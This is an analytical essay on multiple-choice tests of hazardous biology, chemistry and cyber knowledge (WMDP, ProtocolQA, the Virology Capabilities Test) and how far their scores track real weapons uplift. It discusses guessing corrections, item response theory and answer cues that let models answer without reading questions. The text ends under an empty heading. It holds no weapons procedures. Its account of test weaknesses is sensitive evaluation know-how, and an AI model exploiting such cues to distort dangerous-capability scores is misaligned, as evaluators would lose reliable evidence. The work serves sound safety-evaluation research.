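# Multiple-Choice Tests of Hazardous Knowledge and How Far They Overstate Practical Uplift

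## What hazardous-knowledge tests ask and what they stand in for

Hazardous-knowledge tests are sets of questions about biology, chemistry or computer security that AI developers use to estimate whether a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) could help someone make a weapon. Most of the questions are multiple-choice. The model chooses from a fixed list of options, and a program counts how often it picks the one marked correct. A developer can run such a test automatically on every new model and compare the score with last year's. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

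Developers care about the score as a proxy for how much the model adds to a person's ability to do harm.

### Uplift, and why developers rarely measure it

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with only other resources, such as the internet. A model that recites an alarming fact from the first page of search results therefore gives almost no uplift, but one without any secret information could give a lot if it saves a beginner from months of mistakes.

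Measuring uplift directly requires two groups attempting the same task, one with the model and one without, because the same person can't make a first attempt both ways. Much of the work of making a biological weapon happens in a laboratory, so a realistic trial needs benches, materials, weeks of participants' time and a harmless substitute for the dangerous agent. As of June 2025, Ho and Berg found no laboratory trials among the developers' evaluations, which they thought unsurprising given the cost. They suggested running such trials perhaps every six months, since one for each model release may be too expensive.

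Cheaper trials can be hard to interpret. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes one for Beam, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). Twenty people without a science or engineering education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, half of them with Beam and half with a rival model, Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero, and a single participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Reflection says the result is not statistically significant. The trial also had no internet-only group, so it compares the two models but does not measure uplift in the sense above.

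A realistic test would also be dangerous to publish, because questions about the real steps of making a weapon, with an answer key, would amount to a manual. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) say in *The WMDP Benchmark* that they didn't write such a test because a dataset of sensitive information would itself make attackers more capable. A developer can keep a realistic test private, but then outsiders can't check it or run it on other companies' models. The public tests avoid this problem by asking about something close to the dangerous knowledge.

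### The three tests in widest use

Ho and Berg name three public tests as the most common in developers' reports: the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), parts of the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench), and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

WMDP consists of four-option questions written by academics and technical consultants. An early version of the paper lists 4,157 questions. The set now in use has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The biology and chemistry counts appear in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

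Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard: general science, which a model ought to keep; knowledge close to weapons work; and actual weapons instructions. WMDP's questions come only from the middle level and approximate the top level in one of three ways. Some cover a precursor, which a person would need to learn on the way to the dangerous knowledge. Some cover a neighbour, a topic just on the publishable side of a sensitive one. Others cover a component, one part of something that works only when several parts are combined. For biology, they mapped the questions onto the stages of a weapons project, from the first idea through designing, building and testing, and then removed anything sensitive or under US export control. The test therefore deliberately leaves out the knowledge of real concern, and a score is evidence of that knowledge only to the extent that the two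 are correlated.

WMDP has a second intended use, as a benchmark for "unlearning", which covers techniques for removing knowledge from a model after training. A test of unlearning has to detect whether the knowledge is present, and it matters less whether anyone could use it. Ho and Berg suspect this is why many of the items read like a science quiz.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. Their choice of topics gives another reason for caution, though they do not press it. For the building stage, they favoured knowledge that a low-skilled person can mostly find through routine online sources, so even a model that has all of it gives little uplift over the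 internet.

LAB-Bench was released in 2024 to measure whether AI systems can help with everyday biology research, such as finding papers, reading figures, searching databases, handling DNA sequences and planning cloning experiments. It was not designed to test weapons knowledge. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose first author also led the original, calls that benchmark's multiple-choice format a concession to easier grading. ProtocolQA is the part that matters most for risk assessment. Each question is based on a published laboratory protocol (a written step-by-step procedure) with a step altered or deleted. The question describes the bad result that follows, and the model has to choose the change that would fix it. Meta counts 82 such questions. Ho and Berg object that planted errors may not resemble the errors people really make, and that an attacker could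 look up the correct protocol. The second objection seems to me more damaging to ProtocolQA as a measure of uplift, since the correct protocol is part of the internet baseline.

The Virology Capabilities Test comes closest to laboratory practice. SecureBio, a group that works on pandemic prevention, describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions double-blind, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio wanted to test tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or watching and seldom write down. It left out a small amount of material that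 it judged too hazardous, and it notes that the remaining techniques are standard and used daily for beneficial purposes.

Developers usually run the VCT in a multiple-response format. Reflection, which used a July 2026 edition of 279 questions, describes the scoring. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select exactly the true ones. If $S_i$ is the set of true statements for question $i$ and $\hat{S}_i$ is the set the model selects, then over $N$ questions

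$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{S}_i = S_i],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 when the two sets match and 0 otherwise. A model that finds three of four true statements earns nothing.

This strictness helps explain the surprisingly low expert baseline. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions picked to suit their own specialities. SecureBio adds that the answer key records a consensus among several virologists, and that any one of them often disagrees with it. The 22.1% therefore measures how often one specialist fully matches the agreed answer, not the share of laboratory problems a virologist can solve.

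### Scores in 2026

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives 90.9% on WMDP biology, with the model's safeguards switched off for the test. The company, now publishing as SpaceXAI, reports similar figures for the next model in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The table sets them beside older or smaller open-weight models that Meta tested.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | VCT | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
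| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 85.3% | 67.4% | SpaceXAI |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 65.5% | xAI |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 27.3% (text only) | Meta |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | 40.7% (text only) | Meta |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% | 23.8% (text only) | Meta |

WMDP biology shows clear signs of saturation, meaning that leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Grok 4.6 scored 0.9 points below its predecessor on it, a difference of about eleven questions out of 1,273 and well within the sampling error, while its score on practical LAB-Bench questions rose from 71.1% to 80.7%. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b tie on WMDP biology but differ by 13 points on the VCT, though their margins of error overlap slightly because the VCT has only 101 text-only questions. Code World Model, a fairly small model for programming, answers more than three-quarters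 of the WMDP biology questions correctly and does about as well as the human experts on the VCT.

Chemistry scores are harder to compare because developers administer the test differently. Reflection found that open-weight models scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on WMDP chemistry, well below Grok 4.5. Reflection recorded the option letter each model rated most probable immediately after the question, before it could reason, while xAI ran Grok at a high reasoning setting. This may explain some of the gap.

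Models can still improve on the VCT. The best result SecureBio reported in 2025 was 43.8%, from OpenAI's o3, and Grok 4.6 now scores 67.4%. On the text-only part of the newer edition, Reflection measured 56.4% for the best open-weight model and 21.1% for experts. It is hard to say how much higher scores can go, because SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key. Mistakes in the key could account for some of the third that Grok 4.6 missed.

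Laurent and colleagues report that model scores on several parts of LAB-Bench are near saturation or above human level. Their successor test requires free-form answers and uses more realistic material, and model scores on it were 26 to 46 points lower. Format and difficulty changed together, so the drop does not measure how much the answer options had raised scores.

### From a score to uplift

xAI took the results for Grok 4.5, the 90.9% included, as a sign of ["limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor"](xAI).

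Ho and Berg call good results on such tests highly ambiguous. Five steps separate a high score from a beginner who can do more harm with the model than without it, and the inference from one to the other can fail at any step.

1. The model picks the right option. Part of the score may not be knowledge at all, since a model gets some questions right by luck and others from cues in the wording of the options.
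2. The model produces the answer unprompted. A person with a real problem has no list of options to show it, and a model that can recognise an answer may be unable to come up with it. Free-answer tests have a flaw of their own here: a refusal can look like ignorance.
3. The model repairs or writes a whole procedure. Separate facts now have to fit together in the right order, and one bad step can spoil the rest. Suppose a procedure has twenty steps and the model gets each one right nine times in ten, independently. It then gets all twenty right about 12% of the time. Real errors are neither independent nor always fatal, but the arithmetic shows why 90% on single questions need not mean 90% of procedures work.
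4. The help gets across to a novice. The novice has to ask a useful question, understand the reply and notice when it is wrong. SecureBio accepts that detailed troubleshooting questions take some expertise to ask, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where such questions arise.
5. The person succeeds at the bench. This takes trained hands, equipment and materials. Ho and Berg point out that text-based tests generally miss the physical side of tacit knowledge. They also think sceptics may overrate it, since virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory.

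Uplift is the difference between what a person achieves at the bench with a model's help and what the same person would have achieved with a search engine.

In their multiple-choice and multiple-response forms, all three tests measure the first step. ProtocolQA covers repairing procedures and the VCT covers troubleshooting lab work, but in both the model selects from statements that someone else has written. Ho and Berg still consider the VCT substantially more informative about real risk than the other two, because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to find. Some developers also run ProtocolQA without options, which moves it to the second step and partway to the third. Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% on that version, and the newer Grok 4.6 scored 79.6%.

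The steps can also make a model look less useful than it is. A test question usually allows one attempt, while a user can ask again, paste in a photograph of a failed experiment and check the reply against a textbook. A novice who has already narrowed a failure down to two explanations may only need the model to choose between them.

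## How guessing raises scores

A model that knew no biology would still score about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, because each has four options and a blind guess is right one time in four. That 25% is the test's chance floor. Under right-or-wrong grading, a blank scores zero, just as a wrong answer does, so guessing always has a better expected score than leaving a question blank, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves.

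Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly among $m$ options on the rest. Its expected score $s$ is then

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad k = \frac{s - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}.$$

The second formula is the standard correction for guessing. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) traces it to a 1924 paper by Holzinger, who wrote it as $R - W/(m-1)$, where $R$ is the number of right answers and $W$ the number of wrong ones. Each question has one right option and $m-1$ wrong ones, so random guessing produces about one right answer for every $m-1$ wrong ones. Subtracting $W/(m-1)$ removes these lucky guesses from the score. Dividing the result by the number of questions gives $k$.

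On a four-option test, a model that knows 33% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score about 50% on average. Knowing 47% gives a score of 60%, and knowing 87% gives 90%. Guessing raises the score by a third of the share of questions the model got wrong, so the effect shrinks as scores rise. Correcting for it lowers Grok 4.5's score on WMDP biology only from 90.9% to 87.9%, but lowers the score of the weakest open-weight model in the chemistry test that Reflection ran from 58.6% to 45%. Guessing therefore explains little of the leading models' high biology scores, but a good part of a middling chemistry score.

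Correcting test scores for guessing does not change which model scores higher, because every score goes through the same formula. It also does not change who passes, as long as the pass mark is adjusted too. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) simulated exams with five-option questions under three scoring rules, two of which deduct points for wrong answers, and found that pass and fail results were identical under all three. The number of questions mattered much more. When the pass mark was set at 50% knowledge, an examinee who knew 55% of the answers needed 370 questions to have a 95% chance of passing. WMDP chemistry has 408 questions, only slightly more than that.

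### Ruling out some of the options

The correction for blind guessing doesn't account for partial knowledge. Suppose a model can rule out two of the three distractors (the wrong options) on every question but never knows which of the remaining two options is right. It scores 50%, and its corrected score is one third, even though it doesn't know any of the answers. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions, narrows a further share $j$ down to two options and guesses blindly on the rest, its corrected score is $k + j/3$.

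| Score with four options | Share known, if the model guesses blindly on the rest | Share known, if it narrows all the rest to two options |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 60% | 47% | 20% |
| 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 87% | 80% |

Guessing accounts for little of a high score. Even if a model had a 50% chance of guessing each answer it didn't know, a score of 90% would mean it knew four answers in five.

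The correction can also lower a score too much. Kanzow and colleagues report the objection that it treats every wrong answer as a failed guess, when some have other causes. A model that has learned the right answers to 80% of the questions and wrong answers to the other 20% scores 80% without guessing, but the correction lowers its score to 73%.

Language models' mistakes follow patterns. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 189 models answered 31,554 questions. Ability rankings based only on which wrong answers the models chose nearly matched those based on all their answers (a rank correlation of 0.94), because stronger and weaker models choose different distractors. Blind guesses would not reveal ability in this way, so the mistakes must reflect partial knowledge, misconceptions or both. The true share of known answers could therefore be higher or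 lower than the corrected figure.

Evaluators can also ask a model directly which options it can rule out. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a paper from the University of Maryland and two other universities, tested 31 models this way on three general science and knowledge tests. A model earned credit for each wrong option it eliminated, but got nothing if it eliminated the right answer. This method changed the models' ranking more than rewording the usual instructions did, and much more than letting models abstain and deducting points for mistakes. Models with similar scores may therefore differ in how much partial knowledge they have, though some of the reordering may only reflect how well each model handles an unusual task. Llama 3.1, for example, tended not to eliminate any options.

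### A guessing rate for each question

Some questions are easier to guess than others, and a single correction for the whole test ignores this. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, can give each question its own guessing rate. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) writes the three-parameter version as

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (1-c)\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

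Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The guessing parameter $c$ is the probability that a very weak test-taker answers correctly. With $c$ at 0.25, a test-taker whose ability matches the difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% without guessing.

This improves on the simple correction because researchers estimate $c$ from the answers instead of assuming it is $1/m$. A question with two silly distractors might have a $c$ near 0.5, and one with a tempting distractor might have a $c$ well below 0.25. A right answer to the first question is then weaker evidence of ability.

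Adding $c$ has helped little with language models. In Fei and colleagues' data, it raised the accuracy of predicting whether a model would get a question right from 81.6% to 82.3%, and they note that estimates of $c$ are usually unreliable. On English medical questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports a slightly worse fit with $c$. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) cautions that, for language models, $c$ may reflect memorised questions or a leaning towards certain answers as well as luck. A developer with results for only one model can't estimate $c$, because that takes answers from many models to the same questions.

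### Several statements per question

The multiple-response format of the Virology Capabilities Test removes most of the benefit of guessing. A model that marks statements true or false at random gets all four right one time in 16 and all ten right one time in 1,024. Random guessing would therefore score between about 0.1% and 6%, depending on the number of statements in the question, and it accounts for almost none of Grok 4.6's 67.4%. Guessing also adds almost nothing to scores on SecureBio's newer test on human pathogens. Reflection measured scores between 48.3% and 61% on that test for 13 open-weight models, and a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert.

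Partial knowledge still raises scores. A model that correctly judges all but one of the statements has an even chance of full marks if it guesses the other one, however long the list is.

Exact-match scoring can also understate what a model knows. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently, earns full marks on 66% of four-statement questions but only 35% of ten-statement ones. The same calculation can be reversed to estimate accuracy on single statements from a score. If every question had six statements, the virologists' 22.1% would correspond to judging 78% of statements correctly, and Grok 4.6's 67.4% would correspond to 94%. These estimates are rough because judgements about the same experiment are not really independent, but they show a much smaller gap between the model and the experts than the headline scores do.

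Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, found a similar gap when they gave 27 models 1,604 select-all-that-apply questions from law, biomedicine and other fields. OpenAI's o3 had the best exact-match score, 41.8%, although on average 87.5% of the options it selected were correct. Most models selected too few options. When the researchers told three models how many answers were correct, the average exact-match score rose from 33% to 54%. The hint also makes guessing easier by leaving fewer combinations to choose from, so not all of the rise reflects knowledge that exact-match scoring had hidden.

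Giving credit for each statement would raise the score from guessing again. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, scores its four-statement questions this way, so marking the statements at random earns 50% before any correction. In *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, the same student answers averaged from 0.5 to 0.98 points per question, depending on the scoring rule.

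### Adding options and pairing questions

A test with one right answer per question can lower the score expected from guessing by offering more options. Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, tried this on WMDP biology in February 2025, using models that developers have since replaced. They added city names as wrong options and shuffled the list. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, lost 9–13% of their original score when the list grew from four options to ten, and 11–17% when it grew to 26.

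Fewer lucky guesses can't explain the whole drop. By the simple correction for guessing, a model that scores 85% with four options knows 80% of the answers. If it guessed evenly among ten options on the rest, it would score 82%, losing 3.5% of its original score. With 26 options it would lose 5%. A weaker model that started at 73% would lose 7% and 10%. Even these figures overstate the effect of guessing, because a model that can tell a city from a microbe would rule out the added options and keep guessing among the original four. The rest of the drop presumably comes from the difficulty of handling a longer and odder list.

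Ivanov and Volkov also put two questions into one prompt and asked for both answers. They tested eight models on WMDP biology, on GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) and on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU with ten options. On WMDP biology, pairing the questions lowered scores by between about 1% (Mistral Large) and about 32% (GPT-4o mini). (Another chart in the paper gives 23.1 for GPT-4o mini, and the labels are inconsistent about which numbers are percentage points and which are shares of the original score.) Losses were larger on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4o mini solved only a third of the questions it had answered correctly one at a time. On a short version of MMLU with both paired questions and ten options, the smaller models scored below 10%. Ivanov and Volkov suspect that these models could not understand the format.

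Ivanov and Volkov asked WMDP questions in pairs but calculated the losses per individual question, so a blind guess at each question was still right one time in four. The chance would fall to one in 16 only if both answers had to be right. The drop in scores therefore reflects the added workload and the unfamiliar format. Training on paired questions from the chemistry part of WMDP reduced the loss on biology pairs from 31.6% to 23.7% for GPT-4o mini and from 8.5% to 5.3% for GPT-4o. The chemistry questions are unlikely to have taught the models much biology, so the improvement probably came from practice with pairs.

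Ivanov and Volkov expected reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to lose less, but left testing this for later work. In the closest newer experiment, on Korean spelling, Lee and Son (2026) asked models to find the one sentence with an error among 4 to 100 sentences, using the same 30 faulty sentences throughout (*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*). On the harder version, Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell from 98.8% with four options to 85.7% with a hundred, while HyperCLOVA X Think, a Korean model, fell from 92.6% to 21.2%. Losing lucky guesses alone would have lowered HyperCLOVA's score only to about 90%.

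Lee and Son then padded the prompts with irrelevant text and found that length was a minor factor for the Gemini models. The main difficulty was telling so many similar sentences apart. Newer models can therefore still lose points as the list of options grows, at least when the added options are plausible. The effect also depends on the subject. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), GPT-4o did about as well with eleven options as with five on school maths problems, but not on a set of simple reasoning puzzles. It is unclear whether city names would still lower a 2026 model's score on WMDP.

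An evaluator can remove lucky guesses without making the questions harder by asking each question several times with altered options and counting it as known only if the model is right every time. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that ten blind guesses at a five-option question would all be right about once in ten million tries. Reflection ran its biology tests three times but averaged the results, which makes the score less variable but does not change how much of it is expected to come from luck. Requiring every answer to be right still fails if the model picks the right option each time because of how that option is worded.

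## Answers that can be picked without reading the question

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, ran into this problem while trying to remove biology knowledge from small language models. To select questions that a model could reliably answer, they gave Google's Gemma 2B every WMDP biology question with its four options in all 24 possible orders. The model scored 44% on the whole test but got only 172 of the 1,273 questions right in every order. When they removed the question and showed only the options, the model still picked the right one in all 24 orders for 39 of those 172.

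Blind guessing can't explain this, and neither can always choosing the same letter, which would be right in only six of the 24 orders. Something in the options themselves must have indicated the answer.

### The choices-only test

In a choices-only test, a model sees the answer options without the question. If the multiple-choice test works as intended, the model should do no better than chance. Earlier studies had trained models on incomplete inputs, such as the passage from a reading test without its question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, instead gave four open-weight large language models a few worked examples in the prompt, followed by the options from three tests: ARC (school science), MMLU, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

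Models that saw only the answer choices beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, by as much as 33 percentage points. That baseline is the score from always choosing whichever letter is most often correct. Llama 2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag without seeing the scenes it was supposed to continue. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote its wrong ones, so the two may differ in style. Larger models also tended to do better without the question than smaller ones.

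Balepur and colleagues then tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorised the tests. To check this, the researchers kept the question but made all four options identical, left them blank or removed them, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models beat the baseline only once on these prompts, by a small margin.

The second explanation was that some options look right on their own. Without the question, the models did worse on ARC and MMLU when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four together, so they must have been comparing the options.

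The third was that the models infer the question from the options. Each model wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it, and its accuracy on ARC and MMLU was about the same as in the plain choices-only test. The researchers read 50 of Llama 2's successes on ARC. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original. In the failures they read, the invented question never matched. Some of the success without the question thus came from reconstructing it, which takes more skill than picking the longest option.

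### What gives the answer away

The simplest cue is length. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP biology questions, compared with about 25% expected by chance, probably because careful writers add qualifications to make the right answer indisputable and spend less effort on the distractors. "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are also correct most of the time in WMDP biology. Gemma chose "All of the above" even when shuffling had moved it to the top of the list.

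O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, put the figure for the longest option at 46%. Both teams used the same 1,273 questions, so the gap of about 50 questions can't be sampling error. The teams may have measured length differently, though neither team's description confirms this. Farrell and colleagues don't state whether they counted characters or words, or how they treated ties, and these choices can change the result. For example, in one question that O'Brien and colleagues print, the right option is the longest by two characters but has the fewest words.

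Models can also guess by picking the option that differs from the others. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, describe a school-science question whose options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because the others belong in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the engine with a gas stove, which kept the question answerable, and the model wrongly picked the glass bottle. This is only one example, but it shows that removing a cue can stop a model from guessing correctly.

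Question writers cannot see some of the cues that point to the right answer. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) tested whether the right answer tends to be the option people write about most. For each question, they retrieved the five Wikipedia passages closest in meaning to the combined options and matched each passage to the option it most resembled. Always choosing the option with the most passages beat guessing by 0.9 to 9.0 points on four sets of science questions with distractors written by people. The gain was 2.4 points on university immunopharmacology questions, probably the set closest to WMDP in subject.

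These gains are small compared with the 17 to 21 points from picking the longest option, and they did not appear consistently when the researchers searched a broader collection of web text. Zotos and colleagues measured how well a simple rule would do, but did not test whether language models follow it. They also asked 106 people which options the public would recognise most. The answers did not match how common the options were in Wikipedia, and in some sets the relationship was negative. A question writer is therefore unlikely to notice this cue by reading the options.

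Fixing one cue can introduce another. When O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 new biology questions, they told it to try to keep the right answer from being the longest. If the model always did this, a test-taker who knew this could rule out the longest option and guess correctly one time in three. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for flaws in 12 widely used tests and in revised versions of some of them. One revised test was MMLU-Pro, whose added distractors came from a language model. More of its questions were flagged for implausible distractors than in the original MMLU (17% against 7%) and for having a second correct answer (22% against 10%).

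### The audit of WMDP biology

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether removing hazardous biology from a model's training text would leave the model ignorant of it. To tell ignorance from test-taking skill, they first measured how much of WMDP biology models could answer from the options alone. Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%. All three picked the right answer to the same 405 questions, or 31.81% of the test. The researchers treated these as guessable from the options and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset.

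They then tested other models in the normal way, with the questions included.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 cued | 868 robust | Drop from all to robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 9.6 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.04% | 79.51% | 52.42% | 8.6 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.32% | 86.67% | 58.29% | 9.0 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.60% | 87.16% | 61.41% | 8.2 points |
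| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% | 7.8 points |

The correct answers on the cued and robust questions add up to each model's overall score. The unfiltered model answered 297 cued questions and 375 robust ones correctly, for a total of 672 out of 1,273, or 52.79%. OLMo 2 7B answered 351 and 506 correctly, for a total of 857, or 67.32%.

The unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model scored lower when given the questions than the much larger Llama 3.3 did without them. A score in the low fifties on WMDP biology is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the subject.

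Luck alone can't explain the 405 questions. Three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20 questions, or one in 64. If the models had these choices-only scores but their successes were unrelated, all three would be right on about 179. The actual number is more than twice that, so the models were responding to many of the same things in the options. Some luck remains, since two models may have spotted a cue while the third guessed correctly.

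Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, at least for Llama 3.3, the best of the three. Its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, and WMDP came out in March 2024.

Option length doesn't fully explain the models' correct picks either. O'Brien and colleagues print four of the cued questions. In one, the longest option is wrong, yet all three models picked the right one. In another, about how a common type of virus copies itself, the right option is the longest, but it also describes the process so fully that a reader who knows some virology could guess the question.

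The robust subset may still contain cues. The three models' choices-only scores on its 868 questions work out at 27% to 34%, which is close to chance. But these scores could hardly have been high, because the subset excludes every question that all three models got right from the choices alone. A stronger model might use cues that these three missed.

### What the drop in score measures

Removing the cued questions also makes the test harder, so the drop of eight to ten points can't all be attributed to cues in the answer choices. A question can be answerable without its stem because the underlying biology is easy. A model that knows basic virology can often tell which of four statements is true without seeing the question, and it would get the same question right in a normal test.

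The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text help to separate the two effects. If the cued questions needed only test-taking tricks, removing hazardous biology from the training text should hardly have changed the scores on them. Instead, accuracy on the cued questions fell from 73% to 57% with the weaker of two filters and to 49% with the stronger. On the robust questions it fell from 43% to 34% and 35%. (The stronger filter's results on the two subsets imply an overall score of 39.28%, slightly below the 39.91% in the paper.)

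Accuracy fell by more percentage points on the cued questions than on the robust ones, but it also started further above chance, which is 25%. The stronger filter removed about half of the margin above chance on both kinds of question. The weaker filter removed about half of it on the robust questions and a third on the cued ones. So the answers to cued questions depend on biological knowledge almost as much as the answers to robust ones. But after losing much of the relevant biology, the filtered models still got 49% to 57% of the cued questions right, about twice the chance rate. General science that survived the filter could account for some of this, and cues in the wording probably account for some too.

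Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the models relied on cues. The team added falsified biology papers to the training text, expecting scores to fall further, but they often rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text that resembled biology was enough to help the models exploit patterns in the test. One version of the falsified papers left common-knowledge biology intact, though, so the models could also have learned some true facts from it.

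Practice with the format seems to matter less. Training on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice questions raised scores on the robust subset by only about two points for both the unfiltered model and a filtered one.

### Shallow cues or a reconstructed question

The main objection to choices-only tests is that a model may need real knowledge to answer correctly without the question. *BenchMarker* gives the example of a question whose options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also identify the other three as hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can on that basis. Both methods give the same answer, but the second uses much of the knowledge that the question was meant to test.

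Balepur, Desai and Rudinger looked for these strategies in the written reasoning of newer models. They ran 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level Super GPQA. They tested each model with and without the question, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. Every model beat chance using the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning raised choices-only scores in 15 of 36 cases, and scores with the question included in 25 or 27 (the paper gives both numbers). Asking for longer reasoning hardly changed the choices-only results. This suggests that reasoning models score higher mostly because they make better use of the question rather than of cues in the options.

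The results on Super GPQA were less reassuring. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about as well on the options alone as on the complete questions. The gap between the two scores widened when the models reasoned first. This matters for specialist tests such as WMDP because some developers run them without letting the model reason before it answers.

The researchers then sorted 180 pieces of choices-only reasoning on ARC by strategy. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements, looked for patterns among the options or guessed the question. The guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model picked the right option and 9% of the time when it picked a wrong one. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. Shallow cues were more common in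 wrong answers than in right ones on ARC, but not reliably so on MMLU.

*BenchMarker* uses this distinction in a stricter test. Three models answer from the options alone and then guess what the question was. The tool reports a shortcut only if the models' majority answer is right and the guessed question does not match the real one. GPT-5 judged whether the questions matched, and it agreed with human judgements in 82% of cases. Adding the second condition cut the share of suspect questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 83% to 6%. The share was 12% for MMLU and 31% for HellaSwag.

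Balepur and colleagues also found that ten models were, on average, no more accurate on the questions with shortcuts than on the rest, and that removing those questions left the models' ranking unchanged. The shortcuts may still have raised scores, because the questions that contain them may be harder or worse written in other ways.

A match between the guessed question and the real one is imperfect evidence of legitimate reasoning, because in *BenchMarker* the model answers first and guesses the question afterwards. A model that picked an option because it was the longest would then write a question to suit it. If that option was correct, the question would often be correct too, and the tool would count the answer as legitimate. The same problem affects the contrast between 83% and 9%, because a model that has picked the wrong option, for whatever reason, will naturally propose the wrong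 question.

The 2024 experiment avoided this by making the model write the question before choosing an answer, and the match was 42%. Llama 2 was a much weaker model than current ones, so the lower figure isn't conclusive. The figure for current models seems likely to fall between the two.

Whether written reasoning can settle the dispute depends on how faithfully it reflects how the model chose its answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested this by planting cues in 42 questions, such as duplicating the right answer or replacing an option with the word "banana". The models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. But "banana" is an obvious cue among options that describe scientific purposes, and a model that mentions it may still omit a subtler one, such as a small difference in length between options.

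Neither study included WMDP. The filtering results suggest that models use both biological knowledge and shallow cues to answer its cued questions, so it would be wrong either to count all 405 as cheating or to dismiss the audit because models can reconstruct questions.

### How much cues could add to a leading model's score

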